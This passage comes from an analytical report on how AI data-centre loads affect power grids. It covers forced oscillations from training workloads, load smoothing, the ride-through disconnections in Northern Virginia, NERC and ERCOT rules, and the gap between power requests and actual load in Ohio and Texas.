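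In *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) simulated a data centre in three test grids as a load that switches between a high and a low level. In the smallest grid, a 150 MW data centre made up a tenth of the 1,500 MW load and switched at the grid's natural frequency. When the connection to the wider system was weak, the grid stayed stable with swings of 70 MW above and below the average but became unstable at 80 MW. With a connection two or three times as strong, 80 MW swings kept the voltage oscillating, but within bounds.

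The weak version of this grid would have passed an ordinary stability check, which tests whether a small disturbance dies away. The disturbance would have shrunk by about 80% with each cycle. When Krajacic and colleagues cut the generator's damping, the property that makes oscillations die away, to a tenth of its original value, the limit fell to about 41 MW. It rose to 75 MW when the switching frequency was 10% below the natural frequency, and to 136 MW when it was 10% above.

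A data centre can cause oscillations without switching at exactly the grid's resonant frequency, because a load that switches abruptly also contains multiples of its basic frequency. In a second test grid, with a resonance at 0.60 hertz, a data centre switching at 0.20 hertz caused large oscillations through its third multiple, although they were smaller than those from switching at 0.60 hertz. A training step of 10 seconds has a basic frequency of 0.1 hertz, at the edge of the range of natural oscillations, but its third and fifth multiples, 0.3 and 0.5 hertz, are well inside that range.

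A second data centre can strengthen or weaken the oscillation, depending on when it switches. In the third test grid, two sites in the same area roughly doubled the oscillation when they switched together. When the second switched half a cycle after the first, the oscillation fell to about 3% of what one site caused alone.

These are simulations with simplified loads, and real grids have had different problems so far. Mughees and colleagues list only one incident with a sustained oscillation, which involved data centres served by Dominion Energy in Virginia. It ran at about 14.7 hertz, much faster than a training step, and investigators traced it to a single campus. Mughees and colleagues attribute it to the site's power electronics interacting with a weak part of the network, rather than to the rhythm of its computing. They also report that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation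 (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, issued an alert about large computing loads in May 2026. In the alert, NERC named AI training and electric arc furnaces, which melt steel, as the loads most likely to force oscillations.

### Fast changes and unpredictable changes

Several papers describe AI load differently from the Capgemini Research Institute. Bashir and colleagues describe both inference and ordinary data centres as "smooth, diurnal", meaning that their load follows a daily cycle. The Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) attributes repeated site-wide fluctuations to training and says that inference doesn't create similar patterns. Mughees and colleagues compare training, viewed hour by hour, to a "relatively firm industrial load", because the GPUs run close to full power for days or months. An hour contains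 360 steps of 10 seconds, so the dips hardly change the average from one hour to the next.

These papers don't dispute that individual requests are random. Mughees and colleagues say that both the arrival of requests and the computing each one needs are uncertain. The disagreement is about how much unpredictability remains in the combined power draw of thousands of servers. Independent swings partly cancel out when added together, which supports the papers' position. The evidence from whole inference sites is weaker, because Bashir and colleagues' classification offers a description rather than meter readings.

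Bashir and colleagues call changes in the power used for training "externally unpredictable", because jobs start, stop and fail without warning to the grid. This is compatible with Mughees and colleagues' view that the site's operator can anticipate the changes. That operator has the job schedule and can measure the length of a step, but generally doesn't share this information with the grid operator.

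Together, this evidence suggests the following division:

| Timescale | Main causes of change | How predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | Training steps, checkpoints | Very fast but regular |
| Minutes | Jobs starting, ending or failing | Planned starts are predictable to the site; failures are not |
| Hours to a week | Daily and weekly use of inference; training nearly constant | Fairly predictable from past records |
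| Months | New AI products, changes in what a site is used for, cooling in hot weather | Hard, apart from the seasonal pattern of cooling |

Fast, regular changes can still surprise a grid operator who lacks the site's data. Suppose two nearby sites run training jobs with steps of 10.0 and 10.1 seconds. Their power swings will drift in and out of phase about every 17 minutes, so the combined swing will grow and shrink even though each site's swing is regular. If the sites shared their step lengths, the operator could forecast this pattern.

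Failures are harder to predict because they aren't scheduled. One fault can stop a job running on tens of thousands of GPUs, and the data centre's power draw then drops without warning.

Cooling adds a seasonal change in power draw that has little to do with AI models. At the Meta site, Ardestani and colleagues planned for 300 kW of cooling and other mechanical equipment on each 3 MW switchboard. In summer, this equipment drew more than 300 kW for short periods.

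The technical evidence is mixed on whether AI workloads will become more variable, as most of the surveyed executives expect. The newest GPU in *LLM-PowerTrace*, the H200, had the steepest power ramps in fine-tuning, but its average ramp rate in serving was 55 W per second, down from 94 W per second on the older A100. The Capgemini Research Institute expects inference to become the main workload within three to five years, which should make total demand smoother if the sites are spread out. Bashir and colleagues warn that concentrating inference on a few huge campuses would keep the problems that training causes.

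### Smoothing the load

Operators can remove fast power swings without forecasting them. Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA proposed doing this in software, in the GPUs or with energy storage. They tested their proposals on real hardware and in Microsoft's simulator of cloud power use. Companies and researchers have since developed all three approaches.

The software method gives GPUs extra work when their power draw would otherwise drop. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a program that does this and backs off at the peaks. Oracle chose this method partly because it could install the program quickly on machines it already had.

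Filling the low points wastes electricity. Suppose that in each 10-second step a GPU draws 1,000 W for eight seconds and 200 W for two, an average of 840 W. If the program keeps its draw from falling below 800 W, the swing shrinks from 800 W to 200 W, but the average rises 14% to 960 W.

Chip makers have built similar controls into the hardware. On its GB200 system, NVIDIA lets operators limit how fast power rises, set a minimum power level and delay the drop when work stops. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a later system that combines power caps, energy storage and a mode that burns power on purpose. According to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of storage methods, this mode makes power fall more gradually at the end of a job. Oracle argues that the smoothing features in some NVIDIA racks last only one or two years, depending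 on use, and so aren't a practical long-term answer.

Capping power can slow the computing. Ardestani and colleagues found that in a large training job, letting individual GPUs manage their own power caps doesn't work well, because the slowest ones hold up the rest. So when part of the site's electrical equipment nears its limit, Meta lowers the cap on all the GPUs that equipment supplies.

Storage avoids most of the waste. In the example above, a battery or capacitor could absorb 640 W during the two low seconds and return the energy during the other eight, so that the grid would supply a steady 840 W, ignoring losses. For 100,000 GPUs this would take only about 36 kWh of storage, roughly the capacity of a small electric car's battery. The difficulty is that the equipment would have to absorb 64 MW and withstand the wear of repeating the cycle every 10 seconds for months.

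Two designs from 2026 put this storage in or beside the server rack. *EasyRider* combines passive and actively controlled parts to turn abrupt swings into gradual ones, and operators can set it to meet a grid's limit on ramp rates. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10 kW prototype built with $3,500 worth of parts. The prototype powered a training job while keeping the ramp rate on the grid side within a set range. Neither design requires changes to the training software.

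The prototype is still much smaller than a large site needs. Mughees and colleagues report that one rack of NVIDIA's recent Vera Rubin system uses 190 to 230 kW, about twenty times the prototype's capacity. At the prototype's parts cost per kilowatt, covering 100 MW would cost $35 million before installation and maintenance, although mass production could lower the price.

Smoothing works best on swings that last seconds, which power stations can't follow. NVIDIA says generators can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. But storage sized for a training step runs out long before a daily peak ends, and it doesn't reduce the total supply a site needs. Bashir and colleagues note that a 10 GW campus still draws 10 GW however smooth its load is.

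## Why many data centres can leave the grid at the same moment

Even a data centre with a perfectly steady load can drop off the grid in a fraction of a second. When the grid's voltage dips, the site's protective equipment switches the servers to batteries, and sometimes then to diesel generators. The servers keep running, but their load on the grid disappears. Ride-through is a site's ability to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance.

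### How a short circuit removes the load

Most of these disconnections begin with a fault, usually a short circuit on a power line. Current rushes towards the fault, and voltage falls across the surrounding area until circuit breakers cut the line off, often in less than a tenth of a second. Many faults clear by themselves, so automatic equipment then switches the line back on, which engineers call reclosing. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again.

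A voltage dip reaches every nearby data centre at almost the same moment, and each site's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over at once. How long a site stays off the grid depends on its equipment. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, describes the common designs. A battery UPS powers the servers during the dip and returns them to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so the grid loses their load only briefly. A rotary UPS powers them with a flywheel while it starts a diesel engine, and staff usually have to switch the site back to the grid by hand.

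Some sites with battery systems also count voltage dips. After a set number of dips within a set period, typically three in one minute, the site moves to its backup supply and stays there until someone reconnects it. This makes sense for a single site because repeated dips may mean that a longer outage is coming, and the batteries hold only enough energy to cover a short gap or start a generator.

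Many sites react together because a voltage dip gives every UPS in the area the same signal. A centralised UPS typically serves 2 to 5 MW. If such units carried all the load, a loss of 1,500 MW would mean that 300 to 750 of them had reacted to one event.

Power stations are still generating enough for the load that has disconnected, so frequency rises. Voltage also rises because the lines are carrying less power. Generators then have to cut their output, but POWER Magazine reports that those already running at their minimum cannot reduce it further.

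If all the sites reconnected at once, a grid that had adjusted to their loss would be short of generation, so NERC advises grid operators to agree in advance on how fast each large customer may return. At 20 MW a minute, for example, bringing back 1,260 MW would take just over an hour.

### Northern Virginia, July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. PJM places the event in the zone of Dominion Energy, the utility that serves Northern Virginia's cluster of data centres. The line's controls tried three times from each end to restore service. The original fault and these attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Protective equipment worked properly and ended each fault in 42 to 66 milliseconds. In the area that lost load, the voltage fell to between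 25% and 40% of normal.

About 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid. The NERC review found that the customers' own controls disconnected all of it, not the utility's equipment, but doesn't give the number of sites involved. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours, even though the six dips lasted only about a third of a second in total.

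NERC attributes most of the loss to how the line's reclosing sequence interacted with the data centres' counters. Both worked as configured. A counter set to three dips in a minute would never have reached three if the utility had scheduled the second and third rounds of reclosing 45 seconds later. The utility could have worked this out beforehand only if it had known about the counters.

Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Neither rise threatened the grid. The size of the loss worried NERC more, because planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of this much load.

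The Capgemini Research Institute dates this event to summer 2025. That can't be right, because the article it cites appeared in March 2025.

### Larger losses since then

The Dominion zone lost about 1,500 MW again on 17 February 2025. A much larger loss followed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. PJM reports that data centres drawing 2,970 MW moved to backup power immediately. Their departure raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to leave too.

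PJM's total load fell by a net 3,779 MW (3.8%), from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. This is less than the two groups combined, possibly because some load had already returned. PJM's control centre reduced generation and brought the balance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes. The event was the largest of its kind in PJM's history and came 18 months after NERC published its explanation of the first one.

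The second group matters for planning because its sites reacted to the first group leaving the grid as well as to the fault. A study that counted only the sites affected by the original dip would have missed more than 1,000 MW.

Texas has had smaller losses but many more of them. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, has counted 28 events since the start of 2023 in which large computing loads of at least 100 MW dropped off, according to Utility Dive. Texas runs its own grid, which is much smaller than the one Virginia belongs to, so a loss of the same size moves its frequency further. Some of the sites mine cryptocurrency, and in January NERC (2026) published a separate review of how such mines cut their load when voltage dips during faults that the grid's protection clears normally.

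### The data centres' side

A data centre that switches to backup power during a voltage dip is working as its owner intended. Its servers and cooling equipment are sensitive to voltage, and an interruption can stop work for many customers. Nothing in the site's own records looks like a failure, and POWER Magazine's commentary gives this as the reason the industry took so long to treat the switching as a problem.

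Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said after the July 2026 event that data centres are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. Wind and solar farms once had the same problem, because their power electronics disconnected them during minor disturbances. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, concludes from that experience that imposing requirements to stay connected is expensive and technically hard once equipment is already running.

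The cost of a remedy depends on the equipment a site already has. The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency companies, puts dedicated batteries at more than $1.6 million per MW, or over $160 million for a 100 MW site. It also says it knows of no battery system successfully tested at the necessary scale. The council opposes the Texas rules, so its estimate is probably towards the high end. An AI data centre that already has a battery UPS may need only new settings or better controls.

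New settings also carry some risk, because a site that stays on the grid through more dips uses its batteries more often and has less energy left to start its generators if a real outage follows. The owner bears that risk while everyone else on the grid benefits, so the owner has little reason to change the settings unless a rule requires it.

The Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026), which the industry's trade association filed with ERCOT in March, opposed rapid implementation of ride-through but did not reject it outright. The coalition asked for engineers from both sides to work out a solution first, because there are several workable ways to achieve ride-through. It also wanted cooling equipment, whose motors respond to low voltage differently from servers, to be treated separately.

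### NERC's alerts and standards

NERC could not order data centres to change, because its mandatory standards bind only companies on its register. These include grid operators and power-station owners but have never included data centres. NERC therefore began with research and advice, publishing a white paper in July 2025 on the characteristics and risks of large new loads. In September it issued a Level 2 alert, which recommends actions to registered companies and requires them to report back. Their responses were due by 28 January 2026, according to PJM (2025).

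From the answers, NERC found that companies generally lacked adequate processes or methods for dealing with the risks of computing loads, according to its Level 3 alert of 4 May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (NERC, 2026). The alert is only the third at Level 3 in NERC's 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*.

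The alert lists seven "Essential Actions" for grid planners and operators:

1. Collect detailed models and protection settings from computing loads.
2. Study how much of this load a fault could remove, and whether the grid would stay stable.
3. Require a new study when a site grows, changes its settings or takes on a very different use.
4. Test new sites before they enter service, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% with the computers running.
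5. Make sure that ordinary faults don't disconnect these loads, and work with customers on ride-through.
6. Install recorders that capture what each site does during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication between control rooms and data centres.

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that companies "must implement" the seven actions in its alert, but according to the alert itself, the actions are not mandatory and nobody faces a penalty for ignoring them. Companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), answer 33 questions by 3 August. The July loss in Virginia came 12 days before that deadline.

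Binding rules are now close. On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, gave it until 31 December to file the first ones for computing loads. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (FERC, 2026), also requires a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC drafted three. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, sets out the August drafts:

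| Draft standard | What it would require |
|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Connection studies for new sites, and model data that owners update at least every 13 months, including settings for tripping, ride-through and recovery |
| CLO-002 | Operating data for grid operators, working lines of communication, and compliance with operators' instructions |
| CLO-003 | Recorders at the site's connection, and a process for coordinating its protection settings |

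These standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. In May, NERC had been considering thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. The higher thresholds spare smaller sites the paperwork, but ten separately owned 45 MW data centres in one area could cut demand by 450 MW at once, and none of them would have to register.

The standards passed their final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). FERC's approval would make the rules enforceable.

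Even then, none of the three would require a data centre to stay connected during a grid disturbance. NERC left minimum voltage and frequency performance to a later project, and PJM expects the resulting standards in 2027. A draft white paper from NERC's working group recommends using the new Texas rules as the starting point, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

### Ride-through rules in Texas and PJM

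The Texas rules were still a proposal when ERCOT's technical committees debated them in the spring. The state's Public Utility Commission approved them unanimously on 9 July 2026, and they took effect on 1 August. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) gives the voltage limits:

| Voltage at the site's connection, as a share of normal | Minimum time the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
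| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No limit |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to just under 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

All six dips of July 2024 were shorter than these limits. When the voltage falls below 80%, a site may cut its draw from the grid, but it must return to at least 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Batteries can therefore still protect the servers during a dip. Cooling equipment may trip when the voltage is below 35%, which meets part of the Data Center Coalition's request.

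ERCOT also bars a site from disconnecting merely because it has counted a certain number of dips, if the rules require it to ride through each one. Where the equipment makes a counter unavoidable, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds, a threshold close to the six dips in 82 seconds that the Virginia line produced.

Until January 2028, however, a site may leave the grid if the voltage stays above 108% of normal for five seconds and sensitive equipment needs protection. Under this exception, a second wave of departures like the one in July 2026 could still happen.

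A site that fails to ride through a dip gets 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan and 180 to carry it out. ERCOT can order the site off the grid in the meantime if it poses an imminent risk.

A bigger limitation is that the rules exempt sites that were already running on 14 November 2025, and planned sites that had signed their agreements and met certain other conditions by then, unless the owner later makes a major change. The Data Center Coalition first asked ERCOT to move the date to January 2027, then asked for June 2026, but ERCOT kept the original date. The coalition also argued that state law gives ERCOT no power to impose operating rules on retail customers. The commission's staff replied that ERCOT can use authority that the commission delegates to it.

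In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) writes that the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to start operating, and takes this as proof that firm rules don't have to slow development. Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells battery systems to data centres and gains from such rules. The evidence will be better once these sites have been through a few real faults.

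PJM wants to go further than Texas by including existing sites. On 16 November it asked FERC to approve ride-through requirements for computing loads of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. PJM (2026) says it already serves about 10 GW of such load and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. The load lost in July equalled more than a third of that 10 GW, and all of it could disconnect again if the rules covered only new sites.

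### How far the loss can be predicted

Nobody can forecast when a lightning arrester will fail. But planners can calculate in advance how much load a given fault would remove, because protective equipment follows fixed settings. For a single dip, they simulate the fault, find the voltage at each data centre and add up the sites whose settings would make them leave:

load lost = sum of the loads of all sites where the dip crosses the site's own limit

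Suppose a fault lowers the voltage to 60% of normal at a 300 MW site, 75% at a 500 MW site and 88% at a 400 MW site. If each site is set to disconnect below 80%, the first two disconnect and the grid loses 800 MW of demand. If the 500 MW site's limit is really 70%, it stays connected and the loss is only 300 MW. A planner who assumes typical settings can therefore be wrong by 500 MW because of one site, even with a perfect model of the grid.

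Much of NERC's work therefore concerns data. In March 2025 NERC (2025) told an ERCOT task force that it needed to know exactly how every facility responds to a dip. The May alert asks planners to collect each site's UPS settings, the conditions under which it reconnects, and the split between computing and cooling. ERCOT (2026) models computing and cooling separately, for example as 70% electronics and 30% cooling, and surveys large customers for the details.

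With good data, grid operators could work out the largest credible loss from a cluster of data centres and prepare for it, much as they do for the loss of a big power station. They could also limit how much more load connects in a vulnerable area, or change a line's reclosing times.

Some error would remain, because owners change settings and replace equipment, and the behaviour of a UPS depends partly on its maker's own controls. To study repeated dips and second waves, planners need a simulation that follows the voltage from moment to moment, including the rise each time a data centre disconnects. They must also check their models against recordings of real events. NERC's August drafts require owners to document that the settings in their models match the installed equipment. Its working group plans to propose further standards for validating the models and studying the loss of whole clusters.

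## Why more power is requested than will be used

Much of the data centre load that utilities have to plan for exists only as requests for power, which add up to far more than the industry is expected to build. In Texas alone, large customers had requested an estimated 474 GW by August 2026, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026), while the peak load of ERCOT's grid is about 91 GW.

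Walton (2026) reported in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that the Texas queue stood at 438 GW in June and that almost 90% of it was data centres. Those data centres account for roughly 390 GW, while the Capgemini Research Institute cites a forecast that the whole world will add nearly 100 GW of data-centre capacity between 2026 and 2030.

### Why developers file early, large and in several places

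Data-centre companies now sell capacity two to three years in advance but have to plan their electricity supply five to seven years ahead, according to the institute. A developer therefore has to request power well before it knows who will use the building. Utilities have usually handled requests in the order they arrive, which rewards filing early. A manager at Amazon Web Services told the institute that the system is "first in, first out, with no selective treatment".

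Asking for too much power has also been safer than asking for too little. A developer that requests 300 MW and later needs 500 MW may have to queue again for the other 200 MW. If it requests 500 MW at the start, it loses nothing by using less unless the utility charges a deposit or a minimum bill.

Xie and colleagues describe filing in several places as rational risk management, because a developer can't be sure which utility will have power available, at what price, or whether it will get its permits. Suppose that four utilities each have a 40% chance of offering power by the date a developer needs it. One request gives the developer a 40% chance of success. Four requests, if the outcomes are independent, give:

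1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%

Extra requests for power cost almost nothing compared with the project. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets a $100,000 fee for studying a site of 100 MW or more, so three extra requests at that price would cost $300,000. The Capgemini Research Institute cites a forecast of around $3 trillion in investment for nearly 100 GW of new capacity, which works out to about $15 billion for 500 MW.

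If the developer's project is 500 MW, each of the four utilities sees one ordinary request for 500 MW, but together they list 2,000 MW. At least 1,500 MW of that will never be used, even if the developer intends to build.

Projects can also shrink or fail, so the general rule is:

share of requested power that becomes load = chance of completion × share of the requested size used ÷ number of requests

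For example, suppose a developer submits three requests for one project, which has a 70% chance of completion and a final size of 80% of each request. The expected load is 0.7 × 0.8 ÷ 3, or about 19% of the total power requested, even though the project is good and the developer has deceived nobody.

In the Capgemini survey, 82% of executives agreed that requests to several utilities add to uncertainty. This is hard to reconcile with their average estimate that 19% of requests may not materialise. If 81% of requests succeed, and each project can account for only one successful request, the average project can have at most 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.23, requests. Even that requires every project to go ahead. Either duplicate requests are much rarer than the 82% figure implies, or the 19% estimate is too low. The executives may also have counted only requests with no real project behind them, and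 not surplus requests for real projects.

### What happened when AEP Ohio asked for proof

Ohio provides the best test so far, because AEP Ohio, a utility that is part of American Electric Power, collected requests for years and then asked developers to back them with land and money. In 2023 it stopped agreeing to new data-centre connections in central Ohio, citing limits on its grid. Its list of requests grew to more than 30 GW. In July 2025 the state's utility regulator ordered it to introduce a special tariff, a published set of prices and conditions, for new data centres of 25 MW or more (PUCO, 2025). AEP Ohio had negotiated the terms with the regulator's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others.

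New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* gives the results from a letter that the utility sent to the regulator in February 2026:

| What developers had done | Load remaining | Share of the original 30 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Filed a request | More than 30,000 MW | 100% |
| Shown control of a site and requested a paid study | 13,023 MW at 36 sites | 43% |
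| Signed a contract | 5,642 MW | 19% |

The Capgemini Research Institute mentions only the fall to 13 GW. By the end of the process in Ohio, the requested power had fallen by about 81%, whereas the executives expected 19% of requests to fail.

The first drop, of about 17 GW, followed fairly light requirements. A developer had to own, lease or hold an option on a specific site, state its final load and how quickly it would reach that load, and pay $10,000 to $100,000 within 45 days or lose its place. The fees for all 36 sites came to $3.6 million at most, less than $300 per megawatt. A serious developer would hardly notice that cost, so it is more likely that many of those who dropped out had no land, or had read the contract terms and did not want to go further.

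The terms after the study are much stricter. A developer has 60 days to sign two documents. In one, it promises to repay everything AEP Ohio spends on building the connection if it cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months. The other is a supply contract of up to 12 years with a minimum bill. The customer can't leave until five years after its load has finished ramping up, and then has to pay three years of minimum charges.

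The developer must also provide a guarantee or collateral worth half of the minimum charges for the whole contract, unless it has strong credit ratings and cash of more than ten times that amount. These terms discourage duplicate requests more than the study fee does, because a developer with one project can afford four studies, but four of these contracts would oblige it to pay for power at three sites it doesn't intend to use.

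AEP Ohio also adds together the new loads of companies with the same owner, so a company can't avoid the tariff by splitting a large site into several small ones. A customer that no longer needs all its capacity can ask to pass up to a quarter of it to another data centre, but it can't charge for the transfer, which removes one reason to reserve more power than a project needs.

### How much of the missing load was speculative

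AEP Ohio says the more speculative or uncertain projects dropped out because it asked for financial commitments, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). That is probably true of much of the roughly 24 GW, but not necessarily all of it. Developers had been unable to get new connections in central Ohio for about two years, so some with real projects may have built elsewhere. Others may have studied AEP Ohio's plan for serving them and found the power would come too late.

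The collateral rule tests how rich a developer is as well as how serious it is. A large technology company with top credit ratings can avoid posting collateral. A small developer with land and a willing tenant may have to post a very large sum, unless a financial sponsor signs the contract with it. If it can't raise the money or find a sponsor, it leaves the queue, just as a speculator would.

In central Ohio, developers signed contracts for 49% of the load they had paid to have studied, compared with 25% elsewhere in the utility's territory. One possible reason is that the central Ohio developers had already waited through the freeze and were more committed.

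The 81% is therefore the share of power requested in Ohio that did not end up under contract. The share that never had a real project behind it must be smaller, but these figures are not enough to calculate it.

Industrial customers thought AEP Ohio's figures were too high even after the first drop. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members help pay for the grid, had accused the utility of overstating and double-counting speculative load when the regulator approved the tariff, Scioto Post reported. In September 2025, AEP told PJM that its projections included projects that had paid for a study but could not sign a contract until it was complete (AEP, 2025). Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast* reports that the association put the excess in the 13 GW forecast at 3.3 GW or more.

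That summary appeared on 9 February. Three days later, AEP Ohio reported its 5.6 GW of signed contracts, 7.4 GW below the earlier figure, and said PJM's transmission planning would now use the lower figure.

### Texas: more proof and a longer queue

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, which applies to customers of 75 MW or more. According to the Capgemini Research Institute, the law requires developers to disclose overlapping power requests and show a firm financial commitment before their projects can progress.

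The queue has kept growing despite the law. Between the reports of 22 June and 5 August 2026, the total rose by 36 GW, more than a third of the grid's peak load. ERCOT's forecasts implied that the state would have to more than quadruple its energy production within six years. According to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026), ERCOT considers those forecasts wrong because of the influx of data centres.

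Utility Dive reports that AEP Texas, another American Electric Power company, has 36 GW of large loads that comply with Senate Bill 6 and have letters of agreement, up from 13 GW the previous autumn. The company's chief financial officer said hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, now account for more than half of the data-centre load.

The AEP Texas figure is compatible with the experience in Ohio, where conditions made the load shrink. The Ohio figures follow one list of requests as developers drop out, whereas the AEP Texas figure counts the load that has passed a test so far, and developers keep arriving. The Texas figure doesn't show what share of requests passed. A letter of agreement may also commit a developer less firmly than Ohio's 12-year contract. But 36 GW at one utility is about 40% of the whole grid's peak, so it is hard to believe that all of this power will be used, even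 though the requests satisfy the law.

In June 2026 the Texas Public Utility Commission approved a new process in which ERCOT handles large power requests in groups, starting with Batch Zero. Walton (2026), in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*, reported that CenterPoint Energy, which serves the Houston area, expected about 14 GW of its requests to qualify for that first group.

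On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data-centre connections to ERCOT's grid and ordered an audit of the queue, which delayed Batch Zero. Developers would have to disclose who owns and finances each project, how much water it would use and how it would affect the local community. Those that refused could lose access to the grid, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026). By September ERCOT was planning to survey more than 400 data centres, according to *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026).

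Ownership information could help ERCOT find duplicate requests that developers have filed under different company names. But the audit also holds up real projects. The research company BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of load and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026). That is only about a tenth of the queue, which suggests that BloombergNEF did not count most requests as projects close enough to construction to be delayed.

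The pause also made forecasting harder in the short run. Officials warned that it could affect ERCOT's next long-term load forecast, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026). *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reported that state environmental regulators, who issue separate permits, had resumed reviewing data-centre applications by 18 November.

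### Real projects that arrive late

The Capgemini Research Institute's passage on "phantom" requests gives two figures for late, cancelled or blocked projects, but neither measures speculation.

The institute reports that nearly half of the US data-centre projects planned for 2026 are likely to be late or cancelled, and that a main cause is a shortage of transformers, switchgear and batteries. It credits this to Bloomberg but cites an April 2026 article on the news site MSN. These projects were due within the year, so most had probably passed the stage at which speculative requests drop out.

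The other figure is that local opposition was the main reason nearly $64 billion worth of US projects were blocked or delayed "over the past two years". The institute calls this analysis recent, but it cites a March 2025 publication by Data Center Watch. The two years therefore ended more than a year before *AI meets the grid* came out, and the figure excludes projects blocked or delayed since then.

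On this evidence, local opposition also explains little of the gap between requests and load. The forecast that the institute cites implies a cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt, so $64 billion would pay for roughly 2 GW. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be less than the 17 GW that left AEP Ohio's list when the utility asked for land and a fee.

Some delays start with the electricity companies. In the survey, 78% of data-centre executives said grid upgrades take significantly longer than building their own sites, and 74% of electricity executives reported rising costs and delays for critical equipment. If a substation arrives two years late, the data centre will not use the power in the year the utility expected, even though the developer's request was not speculative.

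Late and cancelled projects need different responses. Suppose a utility expects 1,000 MW of new load in 2028. If 400 MW arrives on time, 300 MW arrives in 2030 and 300 MW never comes, the utility has 40% of the expected load at the end of 2028 and 70% at the end of 2030. A power station built for the late load will stand partly idle for two years, whereas one built for the cancelled load may need a new customer.

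### Why the estimates are so far apart

The published shares range from about a fifth to four fifths, largely because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Share that goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who see speculative requests | Requests they expect to materialise | 81% |
| AEP Ohio, including contracts from before the tariff | Megawatts under contract | About 42% |
| Wood Mackenzie | US megawatts that utilities and grid operators are expected to commit to | 28% |
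| Xie and colleagues, on wind, solar and storage | Queued projects that reach commercial operation | Under 25% |
| AEP Ohio, requests under the tariff | Megawatts under contract | 19% |

The two AEP Ohio rows give different percentages because only one includes contracts signed before the tariff took effect. Those contracts cover 12,219 MW and bring the utility's total to 17,861 MW. If the 30 GW list did not include that load, developers had asked for about 42 GW in all and signed for 42% of it. The 19% figure is more useful for judging how reliable a new request is, while the 42% figure is more useful for judging how much of everything developers ever asked for is under contract.

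The executives' figure counts requests rather than megawatts, and executives whose companies already screen requests may have left out the ones rejected early.

Only the row for wind, solar and storage follows projects to completion. A data-centre contract is much stronger evidence than a request, but it sets a maximum load, which the site may take years to reach. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a think-tank policy paper, puts data-centre demand in Ohio at roughly 600 MW today and as much as 3.7 GW by 2030, based on signed agreements. That estimate may leave out the newest contracts, but even before the tariff AEP Ohio had signed contracts for more than three times as much.

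### Better screening, and what developers object to

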